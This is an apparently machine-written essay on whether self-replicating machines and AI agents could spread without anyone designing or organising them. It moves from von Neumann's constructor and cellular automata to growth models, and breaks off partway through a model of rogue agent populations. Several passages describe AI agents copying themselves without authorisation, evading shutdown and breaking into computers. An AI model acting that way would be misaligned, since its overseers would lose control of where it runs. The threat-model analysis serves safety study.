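# Whether self-replicating intelligent machines would spread without human design, and what organisation that would take

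## The question, three positions and the terms

A self-replicating machine makes copies of itself. In 1683 the French writer Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle objected to philosophers who held that animals are machines by pointing out that two dogs put together will eventually produce a third, while two watches left side by side will never produce another watch. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin quote the passage in *Animals and Machines*, a chapter of their history of the subject. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build another as complicated as itself, and in the 1950s people built the first simple self-replicating machines, in software and in hardware. The question now also concerns AI agents, which are AI models connected to software tools so that they can carry out many steps by themselves, including installing software on other computers.

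Such a machine is usually called a replicator. The term is best taken broadly, to mean anything that brings about copies of itself, whether a program, a robot, a factory or a molecule. "Brings about" is deliberately vague because, as *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of the same history, points out, no system reproduces entirely by itself. Copies come from a suitable structure and a suitable environment together. So for any replicator one can ask what the environment contributed, and who or what put it there.

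People disagree about whether intelligent machines would spread if nobody meant them to, or whether somebody would have to design them to spread and arrange their supplies. In arguing about this, people tend to mix up three different claims.

### Three claims

The oldest position, the design claim, is that machines cannot replicate unless someone designs them to. The English clergyman William Paley gave its classic defence in *Natural Theology* (1802). He imagined finding a watch that produced another watch as it ran, using moulds, lathes and files inside its case. He argued that this discovery should only raise our opinion of the watchmaker, because the parent watch causes its offspring in roughly the way that a stream turns corn into flour, by driving a mechanism that someone else arranged. He thought that even an endless series of earlier watches would need a designer, just as a chain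 would need something to hold it up whether it had ten links or infinitely many.

Paley also acknowledged that if the need for a designer shrank as one went back along the series of watches, going back far enough might remove it. In his series the need never shrinks, because each watch is an exact copy of the one before. Taylor and Dorin remark that considering whether the need might shrink brought him very close to imagining small changes adding up from simple beginnings, the step Darwin took for living things in 1859. Paley's reasoning also suggests the right test: the design claim fails if a replicator appears where nobody put one, from parts that could not copy themselves. A copying machine built by a known engineer, however ingenious, is not evidence against the claim.

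However, "designs them to" could mean designing the machine or designing that particular ability into it. If a general-purpose machine built for accountancy worked out how to copy itself, it would refute the claim on the narrower reading. Paley would not have been persuaded, since somebody still made the intricate machine that worked it out.

A weaker position, the organisation claim, is that machines might come to copy themselves unaided but could not multiply without bound unless someone deliberately organised them for it. It rests on the fact that machines can copy themselves without their population growing. A population grows only if its members leave, on average, more than one working copy each before they are lost. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, put this condition for AI systems as additions outpacing losses. Defenders of the claim can point out that every generation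 needs materials, power, repairs and a way round whoever is trying to stop it, and doubt that luck would provide them all.

Any closed environment has room for only so many machines, so "without bound" is best read as runaway growth, in which the machines multiply until they exhaust their resources or something outside stops them. A population that grew this way without anyone arranging its supplies or coordinating its members would count against the organisation claim. A single copy would not, nor would a burst of copies that died away.

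The word "someone" in the organisation claim is a problem because it could include AI agents. If a group of agents divided up among themselves the work of finding more computers to run on, they would be organising deliberately, without a human organiser. The claim would still be literally true, but it would no longer reassure the people who had found it reassuring.

The remaining position, the no-planner claim, is that neither design nor deliberate organisation is needed. Von Neumann came close to it in a 1949 remark about living things, which Taylor and Dorin quote in *From Idea to Reality*. He said that an organism is an extremely improbable arrangement of parts, but that if an accident ever produced one, "from there on the rules of probability do not apply", and there would be many in reasonable surroundings. The novelist Samuel Butler had suggested another way machines could spread without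 a planner in 1863, which *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) describes: people would feed and repair the machines and make new ones.

The no-planner claim is hard to refute because it is only about what is possible. If a hundred accidental replicators stopped replicating, the claim would be less plausible but not disproved. A general reason why they stopped would be stronger evidence against it, such as their needing a resource that only a planner could provide. The design claim and the organisation claim are easier to refute, since each is a claim that something cannot happen, and one clear counterexample would disprove it.

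Refuting both the design claim and the organisation claim would not establish the no-planner claim. A self-copying program might arise from random code and then stagnate. Someone might also write a program to copy itself, with no thought of where it would end up, and that program might grow out of control. The first case would refute the design claim and the second would refute the organisation claim, but neither program would have both arisen by accident and grown out of control.

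### What "without human design" can mean

The phrase "without human design" causes trouble of its own, because the plan can be missing at different points in the story.

Human design can be missing at the start. In an unplanned origin, the ability to replicate arises although nobody built it in. Suppose two colleagues go on holiday and both switch on automatic email replies. A message from one mailbox triggers a reply from the other, which triggers another reply, and so on. Nobody designed this self-perpetuating exchange, which arose from the interaction of two ordinary programs.

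A machine may also already be able to copy itself, and do so although nobody asked it to. This is an unplanned decision to copy. Suppose a café owner tells the cook to get the lunches out on time, and the cook, swamped, calls a cousin and teaches her the whole job, though the owner never asked for a second cook. Similarly, an AI agent told to keep a website running might start a second instance of itself to help. "Decision" here means only that the copying came from the steps the system picked rather than from its instructions, and implies nothing about an inner life.

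In unplanned spread, people build a machine to copy itself, but it multiplies further than they intended. Similarly, a teenager who sends a party invitation to twelve friends with "pass it on" at the bottom wants it to be shared, but doesn't expect four hundred people to come.

None of these is evidence for the others. The email loop persists but does not grow, because the two mailboxes only ever have one message in transit between them. The invitation did grow, but its author wrote it to be copied. The cook recruited one cousin, which gives the owner little evidence about whether the cousin will recruit anybody.

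Research results also tend to address only part of the question. Self-copying programs that appear in a simulation of initially random code are evidence about unplanned origin, but they leave open whether a capable machine would choose to copy itself and whether anything could spread beyond the memory that the experimenters set aside. A worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help) that overruns a network is evidence about unplanned spread, although its programmer gave it the ability to copy. An AI agent that copies itself when told to demonstrates the ability, but not that it would do so without the instruction.

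A system has the capability to replicate if it can do so when it tries, and the propensity if it tries without being asked. This distinction is common in AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The distinction also applies to two dangers that *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the group Palisade Research, lists separately. The first is that people might deliberately release agents that copy themselves, which requires only capability. The second is that an agent might replicate on its own initiative, which also requires propensity.

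To spread, an agent also needs an opportunity to replicate. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent with access to cloud computing can do things relevant to replication, such as creating new computing resources, that a customer-service chatbot cannot. A test that gives an agent every permission it needs therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have those permissions outside the test.

Some current definitions combine several claims. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "rogue replication" as a case in which one or more agents acquire the ability to copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, producing a self-sustaining population that outlives its task without anyone's authorisation. That is a reasonable description of what to fear, but its claims need to be tested separately, because a reader can easily take evidence for one as evidence for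 all of them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication more narrowly, as the deployment of one complete, working replica without human supervision, and treats uncontrolled propagation as a further risk.

### Taylor and Dorin's three kinds of replicator

Replicators also differ in what they do besides copying themselves, and Taylor and Dorin classify them on that basis. A standard-replicator only makes a faithful copy of itself. Paley's self-copying watch is an example, although it also tells the time. Discussion before Darwin was almost entirely about this kind of replicator.

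An evo-replicator (short for evolvable self-replicator) makes copies of itself that can vary, and later generations inherit the variations, so natural selection can act on them. Their builders, who work mostly in software, want the machines to acquire abilities that nobody gave them. Some see this as a route to advanced AI, while others want to understand how intelligent life came about.

A maker-replicator, or manufacturing self-replicator, produces other things to order as well as copies of itself. Its appeal is economic, because a customer pays for one machine, which becomes two, then four, then eight, and output grows with the number of machines. Engineers who work on maker-replicators usually regard evolution as a hazard and look for safeguards against it, since a machine that changes may escape their control. The categories can overlap, as in von Neumann's theoretical design, which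 could both evolve and manufacture other things.

All of these replicators, including the plain copier, could in principle grow by doubling, as Taylor and Dorin note in *More Recent Developments*. Variation could also take the place of a designer, since an evo-replicator could get better at surviving and copying without anyone working out how. An AI agent that copied itself would most resemble the software version of a maker-replicator, because it can do other jobs too. Its copies would be identical unless someone or something altered them.

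In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin describe a trade-off. The more of the reproductive process a replicator controls itself, instead of leaving it to the environment, the more complicated it has to be, but the wider the range of places where it might reproduce. It seems to follow that the replicators most likely to arise by accident are simple ones that depend on very particular surroundings, and that those able to thrive almost anywhere are the least likely to arise that way. AI agents are an unusual exception, because people have already built complicated ones for other purposes.

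### What copying an AI system involves

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models consist of layers of simple connected units. Programmers do not write the rules by hand; during training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve the outputs. These strengths, called weights, are stored as a very long list of numbers in a set of files, and the rest of the program is useless without them. Some developers keep their weights private, while others publish them for anyone to download. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model.

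A model that only answers questions cannot copy anything. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and lets it plan and act over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to its definition that an agent works with little or no human oversight and may delegate tasks to other agents.

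According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an agent that replicates itself fully has to put its weights, its application code and its runtime environment (the supporting software the code needs to run) on another machine. An agent built on an open-weight model can skip the hardest part by downloading the weights afresh. Crawley and Tanaka count a new member of a population only when another active system can help to add more, so files on a disk are not yet a second agent.

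The copy does not need to be trained. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying one only requires moving some files and finding a computer to run them on. Getting access to that computer can be a serious obstacle, because large models need a lot of specialised hardware. The computer itself already exists, with its chips, memory and electricity supply, and copying a program only changes what is stored and running there.

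A robot that copies itself needs metal, plastics and electronics, or the raw materials for them, along with tools to shape and join the parts and energy to drive the tools. If it works unattended for long, it must also repair itself and, as Taylor and Dorin point out, deal with its waste and with robots that have stopped working, which would otherwise clog its surroundings. Somebody or something else must provide whatever it cannot.

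In a 1967 article, which Taylor and Dorin summarise in *More Recent Developments*, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse called that remainder the *Rahmen*, or frame. The frame is everything a self-replicating system draws from outside, which might include raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts and tools. A replicator that needs a more elaborate frame is less autonomous. An AI agent that copies itself is therefore not very autonomous, since its frame includes chip factories, power stations and data centre staff. It could spread fast through existing computers, but it would not add to their number by copying itself. A machine that built copies of itself from ore would probably be far slower to start, but each copy would add to the stock of hardware.

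People built those computers deliberately, but not to help a replicator spread. A defender of the organisation claim can say that humans therefore arranged everything that mattered. An opponent can reply that farmers built granaries but did not organise the rats that got into them. For software, much of the disagreement is about whether the deliberate organisation has to be aimed at the spread, or whether it is enough that the spread could not have happened without it.

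## What the logic of self-reproduction requires

The quickest way to defend the design claim would be to prove that a machine cannot, on its own, build another as complicated as itself, so that somebody cleverer always has to step in. Ordinary machines make this plausible. A lathe is more complicated than the screws it cuts, and a car factory is more complicated than a car. In a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*, von Neumann set out the reasoning behind this impression. If machine A can build machine B, then A must somehow contain a complete description of B, along with equipment to read it and act on it. So A ought to be more complicated than B, and each generation simpler than the one before.

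Living things break this rule. Their offspring are as complicated as they are, and as they evolved, descendants have become more complicated than their ancestors. Von Neumann suspected that the rule held only for fairly simple machines, and asked what logical organisation would be enough for an automaton (a machine that runs by itself) to reproduce.

### Von Neumann's machine

He pictured a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple component float in large numbers. He asked whether someone could build a machine from these components that, once dropped into the reservoir, would assemble another machine exactly like itself. In one version he listed eight kinds of part: four that handled signals, a rigid girder, a contracting muscle, a welding device and a cutting device.

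What self-reproduction requires depends on the parts a machine is built from. *From Idea to Reality* quotes von Neumann's warning that choosing these parts badly can make one miss the problem. Parts that are too large already do what needs explaining, while parts as small as atoms leave the inquiry stuck in physics and chemistry before it reaches organisation.

Von Neumann borrowed his main idea from the mathematician Alan Turing, who had shown in the 1930s that one computing machine can imitate any other if given a coded description of it. Turing's machine only writes marks on a tape, but von Neumann's would work on parts like its own, so its output could be another machine.

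His design has three units. The constructor, A, builds any machine whose coded description it receives, which makes it a universal constructor. The copier, B, duplicates any description without acting on what it says. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off. The three units carry a tape that describes A, B and C, and reproduction then goes as follows:

1. C switches on A, which reads the tape and builds a new A, B and C from loose parts.
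2. C switches on B, which makes a second copy of the tape.
3. C puts the second tape into the new machine and cuts it loose.

The new machine has the same units and the same tape as its parent, so it can reproduce too. The units can reproduce only in combination, because A can do nothing without a description, B can copy only descriptions, and C only operates switches.

### Why the description does not have to describe itself

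A machine that carries a complete description of itself seems to need a description of that description too, and so on. Von Neumann quantified the difficulty for a later version of the machine, set on a grid of square cells. A machine filling a rectangle of α by β cells has at most αβ cells. Its description has to list the state of every cell, with a comma after each, and then give the rectangle's size and position. This takes at least 2αβ + 12 cells, so the description can't fit inside the machine.

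His solution was a tape that describes only A, B and C, and not itself. B duplicates the old tape to give the new machine its own. The same tape serves both as instructions for A and as a string of marks for B to copy.

An English sentence can do this too. Suppose someone follows this instruction: Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:" They will write exactly what they were given. The words outside the quotation marks are the instruction, and those inside are the text to copy.

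A, B and C must be able to handle any description, so an engineer can finish designing them before writing the tape that describes them. As von Neumann pointed out in the lecture, adding the tape afterwards does not change the machine it describes, so the design is not circular.

He also considered a machine that would copy itself by inspecting its own body, without a tape. He expected that probing an active part might trigger it and so change it, whereas a tape does not change while a machine reads it. He suspected that self-inspection would lead to logical contradictions too.

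The tape method is covered by a general result in logic, the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938. For any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is some program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f(n) is a program that prints the text of program n and stops, then e prints its own text. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* notes that such a program might seem impossible, since one would apparently have to know its text before writing it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives von Neumann's machine from the same theorem by replacing "print x" with "build a machine according to description x".

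The theorem assumes a computer that runs e, just as von Neumann assumed the reservoir and its parts. He also left fuel and repair for later and, as *From Idea to Reality* observes, did not address how the first such machine might arise.

### Why some changes are inherited

Suppose an accident alters one element of the machine at random. If the element is in the body, the machine will often stop reproducing, for example because C no longer switches B on. If it does still reproduce, its offspring will normally be sound, because A builds them from the tape and the tape has not changed. (Damage that made B miscopy the tape would be an exception.)

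A change to the tape, by contrast, is inherited, because A builds the offspring to the altered description and B copies that description into it. Most such changes will affect the description of A, B or C and leave the offspring unable to reproduce. But the tape can also describe a further device, F, that has no part in reproduction. If an accident changes that part of the tape, the offspring makes a slightly different device, F′, and can still reproduce. In the lecture, von Neumann compared changes to A, B or C to lethal mutations, and changes to F to mutations that organisms survive. An engineer who wanted machines that could not evolve would therefore need, above all, to protect the tape from changes.

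He compared the tape to a gene and B's copying to the duplication of genetic material, five years before anyone worked out the structure of DNA. But he thought a real gene probably holds only general cues, not a full description of what it helps to build.

### The threshold of complexity

The extra device also shows how a machine could have offspring more complicated than itself. A can build something larger than A because the extra detail comes from the tape, and the design doesn't limit the tape's length. If an accident altered the tape to describe a more elaborate F, the offspring would be more elaborate than its parent and would pass the change on.

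Von Neumann concluded that complication is "degenerative" below a certain minimum level, where machines can make only machines simpler than themselves. Above that level, machines can make others that are equally complex or even more complex. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he guessed that the minimum was in the millions of simple parts.

This is a fairly loose conjecture. He said that he had no proper definition of complication, and he did not prove that every smaller machine must fail. His evidence was a design that worked above the supposed threshold and everyday experience of lathes and factories below it.

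According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, von Neumann was looking for the least organisation that would let machines evolve by inherited variation. People sometimes take his threshold to be the least complexity that any replicator needs, but he regarded bare copying as trivial, since crystals do it. A simple replicator below the threshold is therefore no counterexample to his view, but it does matter for the design claim, which is about replicators of every kind.

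### How small a replicator can be

Von Neumann moved his machine from the reservoir to a cellular automaton at the suggestion of the mathematician Stanisław Ulam. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a fixed number of states. At each time step, the same rule sets every cell's new state from its current state and those of its neighbours. A machine on the grid is a pattern of states, and it reproduces when the rule creates a second copy of the pattern elsewhere.

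Each cell in von Neumann's grid could be in one of 29 states. He died in 1957 with the work unfinished, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed it for publication in 1966. Computers of the time could not have run the result. In 1995 Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation, using 32 states. The machine's body took up 6,329 cells and its tape 145,315, and it needed 63 billion ticks to copy itself once. William Buckley published a version in the original 29 states in 2008, with a tape about sixteen times as large as the body.

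In 1968 Edgar Codd, a British computer scientist, asked what organisation is necessary for self-reproduction, rather than what is sufficient. He simplified the cells of the grid to only eight states each and found that a universal constructor could still reproduce. This showed that his organisation was sufficient but not that it was necessary, since a simpler one might exist. His machine was so large that nobody built it until Tim Hutton did in 2009.

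In 1984 Christopher Langton designed a replicator without a universal constructor. It is a small square loop with an arm, and a string of signals circulates inside it. When the string reaches the base of the arm, the loop copies it. One copy continues round the loop, while the other travels along the arm and makes the tip grow or turn left. After four sides the arm closes into a new loop, with the signals already inside, and the two loops separate. The signals are both instructions to follow and text to copy, as on von Neumann's tape, but the loop can build only another loop.

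| Designer | States per cell | Cells in the replicator | Can it build other machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann (Buckley's version) | 29 | about 313,000 | yes |
| Codd (Hutton's version) | 8 | about 283 million | yes |
| John Devore, revising Codd's design | 8 | about 95,000 | yes |
| Langton | 8 | 86 | no |
| John Byl | 6 | 12 | no |

Newman (1989), in *Update on Self-Reproducing Automata*, reports that he ended an earlier article with a challenge, and that the mathematician Byl met it with a replicator that was much simpler than Langton's and copied itself in 25 ticks. Any replicator named as the smallest possible may likewise be superseded by a smaller one.

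The table shows a wide gap between machines that can build other things and those that cannot. Perrier, Sipper and Zahnd (1996), in *Toward a viable, self-reproducing universal computer*, described the field as a choice between capable machines too complex to simulate and very simple ones that did nothing except copy themselves. Nearly all the organisation in von Neumann's machine is there to let it build things other than itself.

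So bare copying needs very little organisation in the replicator. However, the grid's rule carries out part of the copying, and Langton and Byl chose their rules to suit their loops. In the extreme case, a rule that filled every empty cell next to a full one would make each full cell a replicator. Arbib (1966) made the trade-off explicit in *Simple Self-Reproducing Universal Automata*, where he let each cell run its own program of up to 20 instructions, which made the self-reproducing machine simple to program. The number of cells in a replicator therefore means little unless one also knows how much its surroundings contribute, and a replicator that seems undesigned may still depend on designed rules.

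### Crowding and coordination

Von Neumann also considered crowding on the grid, which bears on how much organisation self-replication would take. If each machine makes one offspring and places it at a fixed distance and direction from itself, the machines form a straight line and none overlap. A machine that makes more than one offspring has to change the distance or direction each time, or it will try to build the second on top of the first. Its offspring will be reproducing in the same way, so the rule has to keep all the branches of the family apart. Von Neumann thought that this sounded complicated but that some suitable arithmetic would solve it.

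Each machine can carry that arithmetic in its own controller. The family would then spread in an orderly way with nobody directing it, although von Neumann planned the arithmetic. He also gave the family an empty grid, and he expected unpredictable malfunctions if the machines ran into other active patterns. The grid machines have turned out to be so fragile that most disturbances make them fall apart, so they hardly evolve, even though the design allows it in principle.

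### Rosen's paradox

In 1959 the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that the idea of a self-reproducing automaton contained a contradiction. If he was right, such a machine would be impossible even with a human designer.

Rosen treated an automaton as a mathematical function that turns materials from its surroundings into products. A self-reproducing automaton is one of its own products, so the function has to belong to its own set of outputs. But mathematicians normally define a function only after specifying its possible inputs and outputs. The set of outputs would have to exist before the function, which is impossible here because the function is one of its members.

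A similar difficulty arose in Rosen's model of living things as "metabolism-repair systems", in which any function can also be the output of another function. *Replication via Invalidating the Applicability of the Fixed Point Theorem* (2008) compares it to Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. (If that set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is.)

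One reply to Rosen's paradox is to change the set theory behind it. Standard set theory has an axiom that forbids a set to contain itself, either directly or through a chain of other sets, and a function that is one of its own outputs would violate it. Mathematicians can replace this axiom without introducing new contradictions. *Replication via Invalidating the Applicability of the Fixed Point Theorem* explains that in the resulting hyperset theory, the circularity in Rosen's paradox is no longer a contradiction.

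A more direct reply is that von Neumann's machine never needed such a function. The self-printing program e outputs its own text, which is a string of symbols and not the function that e computes, so the function does not have to be among its own outputs. Similarly, a parent machine and its offspring are separate objects built from the same description, and neither has to exist before itself. Rosen's argument therefore rules out one way of modelling reproduction, but it does not rule out self-reproducing machines. The hyperset reply is useful to someone who wants to keep Rosen's model, but the possibility of machine replication does not depend on it.

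A detailed technical study from 1980 also found no "insoluble paradoxes" in the idea of self-replicating machines (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

### Accurate copying under laws that contain no design

This shows that von Neumann's organisation is sufficient for self-reproduction, but not that it is necessary, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* states that other arrangements are possible. It also leaves open whether the laws of physics would have to be made to suit the replicator, as the rules of Langton's grid were.

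In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner argued that self-reproduction was infinitely unlikely unless the laws of nature were tailored to permit it. He considered all the ways a complicated organism and its surroundings could interact under quantum theory, and calculated that only a vanishingly small fraction of them would produce a copy of the organism.

In *Constructor Theory of Life*, Marletto (2014) replies to Wigner with constructor theory, a proposed approach to physics whose basic statements are about which transformations are possible and which are impossible. A constructor is anything that causes a transformation and remains able to cause it again, such as a catalyst or a factory. A transformation is possible if the laws of physics allow a constructor to perform it to any accuracy short of perfection.

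Marletto then defines laws that contain no design. Generic resources are simple things available in practically unlimited amounts, such as water, light and small molecules. Under no-design laws, they can do only a few simple things, and not very accurately. They can also never produce a good constructor for anything more complicated by acting on one another alone. Laws would contain design if they allowed a bacterium to appear fully formed out of water and simple molecules, or if mutations always tended to be improvements under them.

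Marletto starts with a car factory to work out whether an accurate self-reproducer could exist under such laws. Nature does not supply car factories, so the factory has to make cars through smaller jobs, and do those through still smaller ones, until it reaches steps that happen by themselves, such as metal oxidising in air. Something in the factory, which Marletto calls the recipe, has to specify which jobs to do and when. The rest of the factory carries out the jobs blindly and could make other things if it had a different recipe.

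The factory also wears out, so to keep going it has to renew both its machinery and its recipe. It can rebuild the machinery by following the recipe, but if it needed a second recipe to rebuild the first, it would need a third to rebuild the second, and so on forever. So it has to copy the recipe piece by piece, without interpreting it. Copying will introduce errors, and the factory can correct them only if the recipe is digital, meaning that its pieces come in a limited number of distinct kinds, like letters. If every intermediate value were allowed, a slightly wrong piece would look just like a correct piece of another kind.

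A self-reproducer is a factory whose product is itself, so the same argument implies that it has a digital recipe, which it copies, and a body, which it rebuilds. Von Neumann had shown that this arrangement is sufficient for self-reproduction. Marletto argues that under no-design laws it is also necessary if the copying has to be accurate. An organism that copied its body directly would have nothing to check the copy against, so errors would accumulate over generations.

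Marletto finds that self-reproduction places only one non-trivial condition on the laws of physics, which is that they allow physical things to store and copy digital information. Self-reproduction also requires time, energy and raw materials. Marletto thinks Wigner's calculation against self-reproduction is wrong because it would also rule out car factories. An interaction that is very unusual as a whole can still consist of ordinary steps in an order that a recipe controls.

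Marletto argues that the recipe needs no designer, because natural selection can produce it, starting from crude replicators such as short strands of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA). These could form by chance from generic resources before any accurate copying machinery existed, and they need no recipe because they copy themselves so inaccurately.

Marletto sets aside the question of whether the laws of nature are themselves a kind of design, so a follower of Paley could still say that somebody provided a world in which information can be stored. Constructor theory is also only a proposal. *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) repeats the conclusions about life but places possible tests of them among the more speculative ones. I think the argument about recipes is stronger than constructor theory as a whole, because it relies mainly on the facts that things wear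 out and that copying introduces errors.

### Possible, but how likely?

Self-reproduction does not logically require a designer. Von Neumann's machine reproduces because of how its parts are arranged, and it would reproduce just as well if they had come together that way by chance. If Marletto is right, the arrangement does not have to be built into the laws of physics either.

But people designed every replicator in the table, so none of them is an example of unplanned origin. A defender of the design claim can concede that the arrangement could arise without help and still argue that this is too improbable, which logic alone cannot refute. Marletto is explicit that the argument concerns what is possible, and that how probable it is on a planet like ours is a separate scientific question.

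If every cell in a patch of grid took one of eight states at random, the chance of getting exactly Langton's 86 cells would be about one in 5 × 10⁷⁷ (8⁸⁶). For Byl's 12 cells with six states, it would be about one in two billion (6¹²). For Buckley's version of von Neumann's machine, it would be one in a number with more than 450,000 digits. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, since other patterns might also copy themselves and a replicator might come together in stages. But they also leave out the difficulty of getting suitable rules, which Langton and Byl chose. The odds depend on how small a replicator can be under rules that nobody chose for the purpose, which researchers can at least explore with simulations that start from random code.

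Copying software is easier in one respect, because computers already do the work of A and B. A program that moves between computers can therefore consist of little more than the tape.

We also can't tell from the logic whether a replicator would last once it had appeared. According to Marletto, natural selection can begin only if each kind of replicator leaves, on average, at least one viable offspring in its lifetime. A very poor copier can do that in rich and steady surroundings, but in harsher ones a replicator needs a body with many working parts.

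## When a population of copies grows and when it dies out

Marletto's minimum of one viable offspring per replicator is nearly the condition for any population of copies to grow. A replicator's reproduction number, R, is the average number of working copies it makes before it is gone. A copy counts as working only if it can make copies itself.

The simplest model of a population of copies is a branching process, in which each member leaves a random number of offspring, independently of the others. Francis Galton studied it in the nineteenth century, when Victorians worried that aristocratic surnames were dying out.

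If each replicator leaves R copies on average, the nth generation descended from one replicator has Rⁿ members on average. When R is 0.9, a thousand replicators become 900, then 810, and after 66 generations the average is below one, so every line eventually dies out. Lines also die out when R is exactly 1, unless every member leaves exactly one copy, because the population drifts up and down by chance and cannot recover from zero. Apart from that exception, a line has some chance of lasting forever only if R is above 1. *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures* sets out this result for diseases.

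A population can still die out early when R, the average number of copies each replicator leaves, is above 1. Suppose each replicator leaves two copies with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, so that R is 1.2. Let d be the chance that the line from one replicator dies out. Either the replicator leaves no copies, or it leaves two and both of their lines die out, so d = 0.4 + 0.6d². The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the smaller one is the correct value of d, so two lines in three die out even though the population grows on average.

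The odds of dying out also depend on how evenly the replicators reproduce. If each leaves no copies with probability 0.1, one with probability 0.6 and two with probability 0.3, R is still 1.2, but only one line in three dies out. If each leaves either a hundred copies or none, with equal probability, R is 50, but slightly more than half of lines still die out.

Epidemiologists use the same mathematics to judge whether a few cases of a disease will become an epidemic. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) gives the standard estimate that, when R is above 1, n initial cases start an epidemic with probability 1 − (1/R)ⁿ. With an R of 2, a single case does so half the time and ten cases almost always do. In the paper's simulations of outbreaks with this R, starting from one case in a population of 1,000, nearly all infected either at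 most 20 people or between 700 and 860.

So a replicator that died out once or twice may still have had an R above 1. If accidents kept producing replicators with an R of 1.1, each would have about one chance in eleven of taking off by this formula, but the chance that at least one of 25 took off would be about 91%. The no-planner claim can therefore hold even if each accident is unlikely to succeed, provided there are enough of them.

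A branching process assumes that copies reproduce and fail independently of one another, which is doubtful for AI agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster, and treats independence only as a baseline. If a thousand copies of one agent all depend on the same security hole, one repair could remove them all, however high R had been.

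### Doubling and levelling off

How fast a population grows depends on the length of a generation as well as on R. The doubling time is the length of a generation multiplied by ln 2 / ln R. With an R of 1.2, a population doubles about every 3.8 generations. A program with that R and hour-long generations would go from one copy to a million in a little over three days. A factory with an R of 3 and year-long generations would take almost thirteen years.

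Neither could go on like this forever. The usual way to include limited resources is the logistic equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the size of the population, r is its growth rate per member when resources are plentiful and K is the largest population that the surroundings can support. At a tenth of K, each member contributes 90% as much growth as it would with unlimited room. At half of K it contributes 50%, and at K growth stops. The equation has two resting points, zero and K, and a small population moves away from zero and towards K (Fadai and Simpson, 2020, *Population Dynamics with Threshold Effects Give Rise to a Diverse Family*).

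A similar slowdown appears in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), where harmful text passed between AI agents with an R of 1.3 to 2.1 at first, and then of less than 1 as the supply of uninfected agents shrank. (The text spread, but the agents themselves did not multiply.)

For a machine that builds copies of itself from ore, K depends on materials and energy. For AI agents, it depends on how many sufficiently powerful computers they can get into. In both cases, runaway growth ends at or before K, which might be anything from a few dozen to many millions.

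### Copying errors

Longer descriptions are harder to copy without mistakes. If a description has L symbols and the copier gets each one wrong with probability u, the fraction of perfect copies is (1 − u)ᴸ. Suppose a replicator makes two copies of itself and any mistake is fatal. Then R is 2(1 − u)ᴸ, and the population can grow only if more than half of the copies are perfect, which limits L to about 0.69/u. A copier that gets one symbol in a thousand wrong can sustain a description of at most about 690 symbols. For the 145,315-cell tape in Nobili and Pesavento's version of von Neumann's machine, the error rate would have to be below about one in 210,000.

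In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen studied what happens when faulty copies can still reproduce. He found an error threshold, a rate of copying errors above which a population loses the information that its best members carried. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) reduces the idea to two types. In one example, the original type has three offspring and an inferior type has two, and errors are twice as common among the original's offspring. An error turns the original's offspring into the inferior type and kills offspring of the inferior type.

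Suppose the original leaves three offspring, half of them faulty, and the inferior type leaves two, a quarter of them faulty. Each type then leaves 1.5 sound offspring of its own kind, which puts the population at the error threshold. If the error rate rises further, the original disappears and the inferior type takes over. The population is still growing, which is why Bull and colleagues distinguish crossing the error threshold from extinction. A population of machines could likewise keep spreading after losing abilities its first members had.

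According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, whether the threshold exists and where it lies depend on how much harm each error does, and most studies have used a simplified case in which no error is fatal.

Copying errors are mainly an obstacle to replicators arising by accident. Such a replicator would probably copy itself badly, so it would have to be short. Accurate copying needs extra machinery, but the instructions for that machinery would make the replicator too long to copy reliably without it. Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed that several short molecules could get round this by forming a ring in which each helps the next to copy itself, so that together they preserve more information than any one of them could. AI agents largely avoid the problem because computers can check a copied file against the original and copy it again if they differ.

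### Agents that work alone

Crawley and Tanaka apply this kind of reasoning to AI agents that try to increase their numbers without permission. Agents might break into computers and install more agents there. They might also recruit agents that are already running, which increases the population without any copying. A controlling agent and its internal helpers count as one member if they act as a single system. Members drop out when they use up their computing budgets or lose access to their computers, or when someone detects them and shuts them down.

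Each agent makes one attempt per interval. Let q be the chance that the attempt succeeds, k the average number of agents gained from a success, and m the fraction of the population lost in the interval. A population of N agents gains kqN and loses mN, so its growth rate per interval is kq − m. The population grows if q is above m/k and shrinks if q is below m/k.

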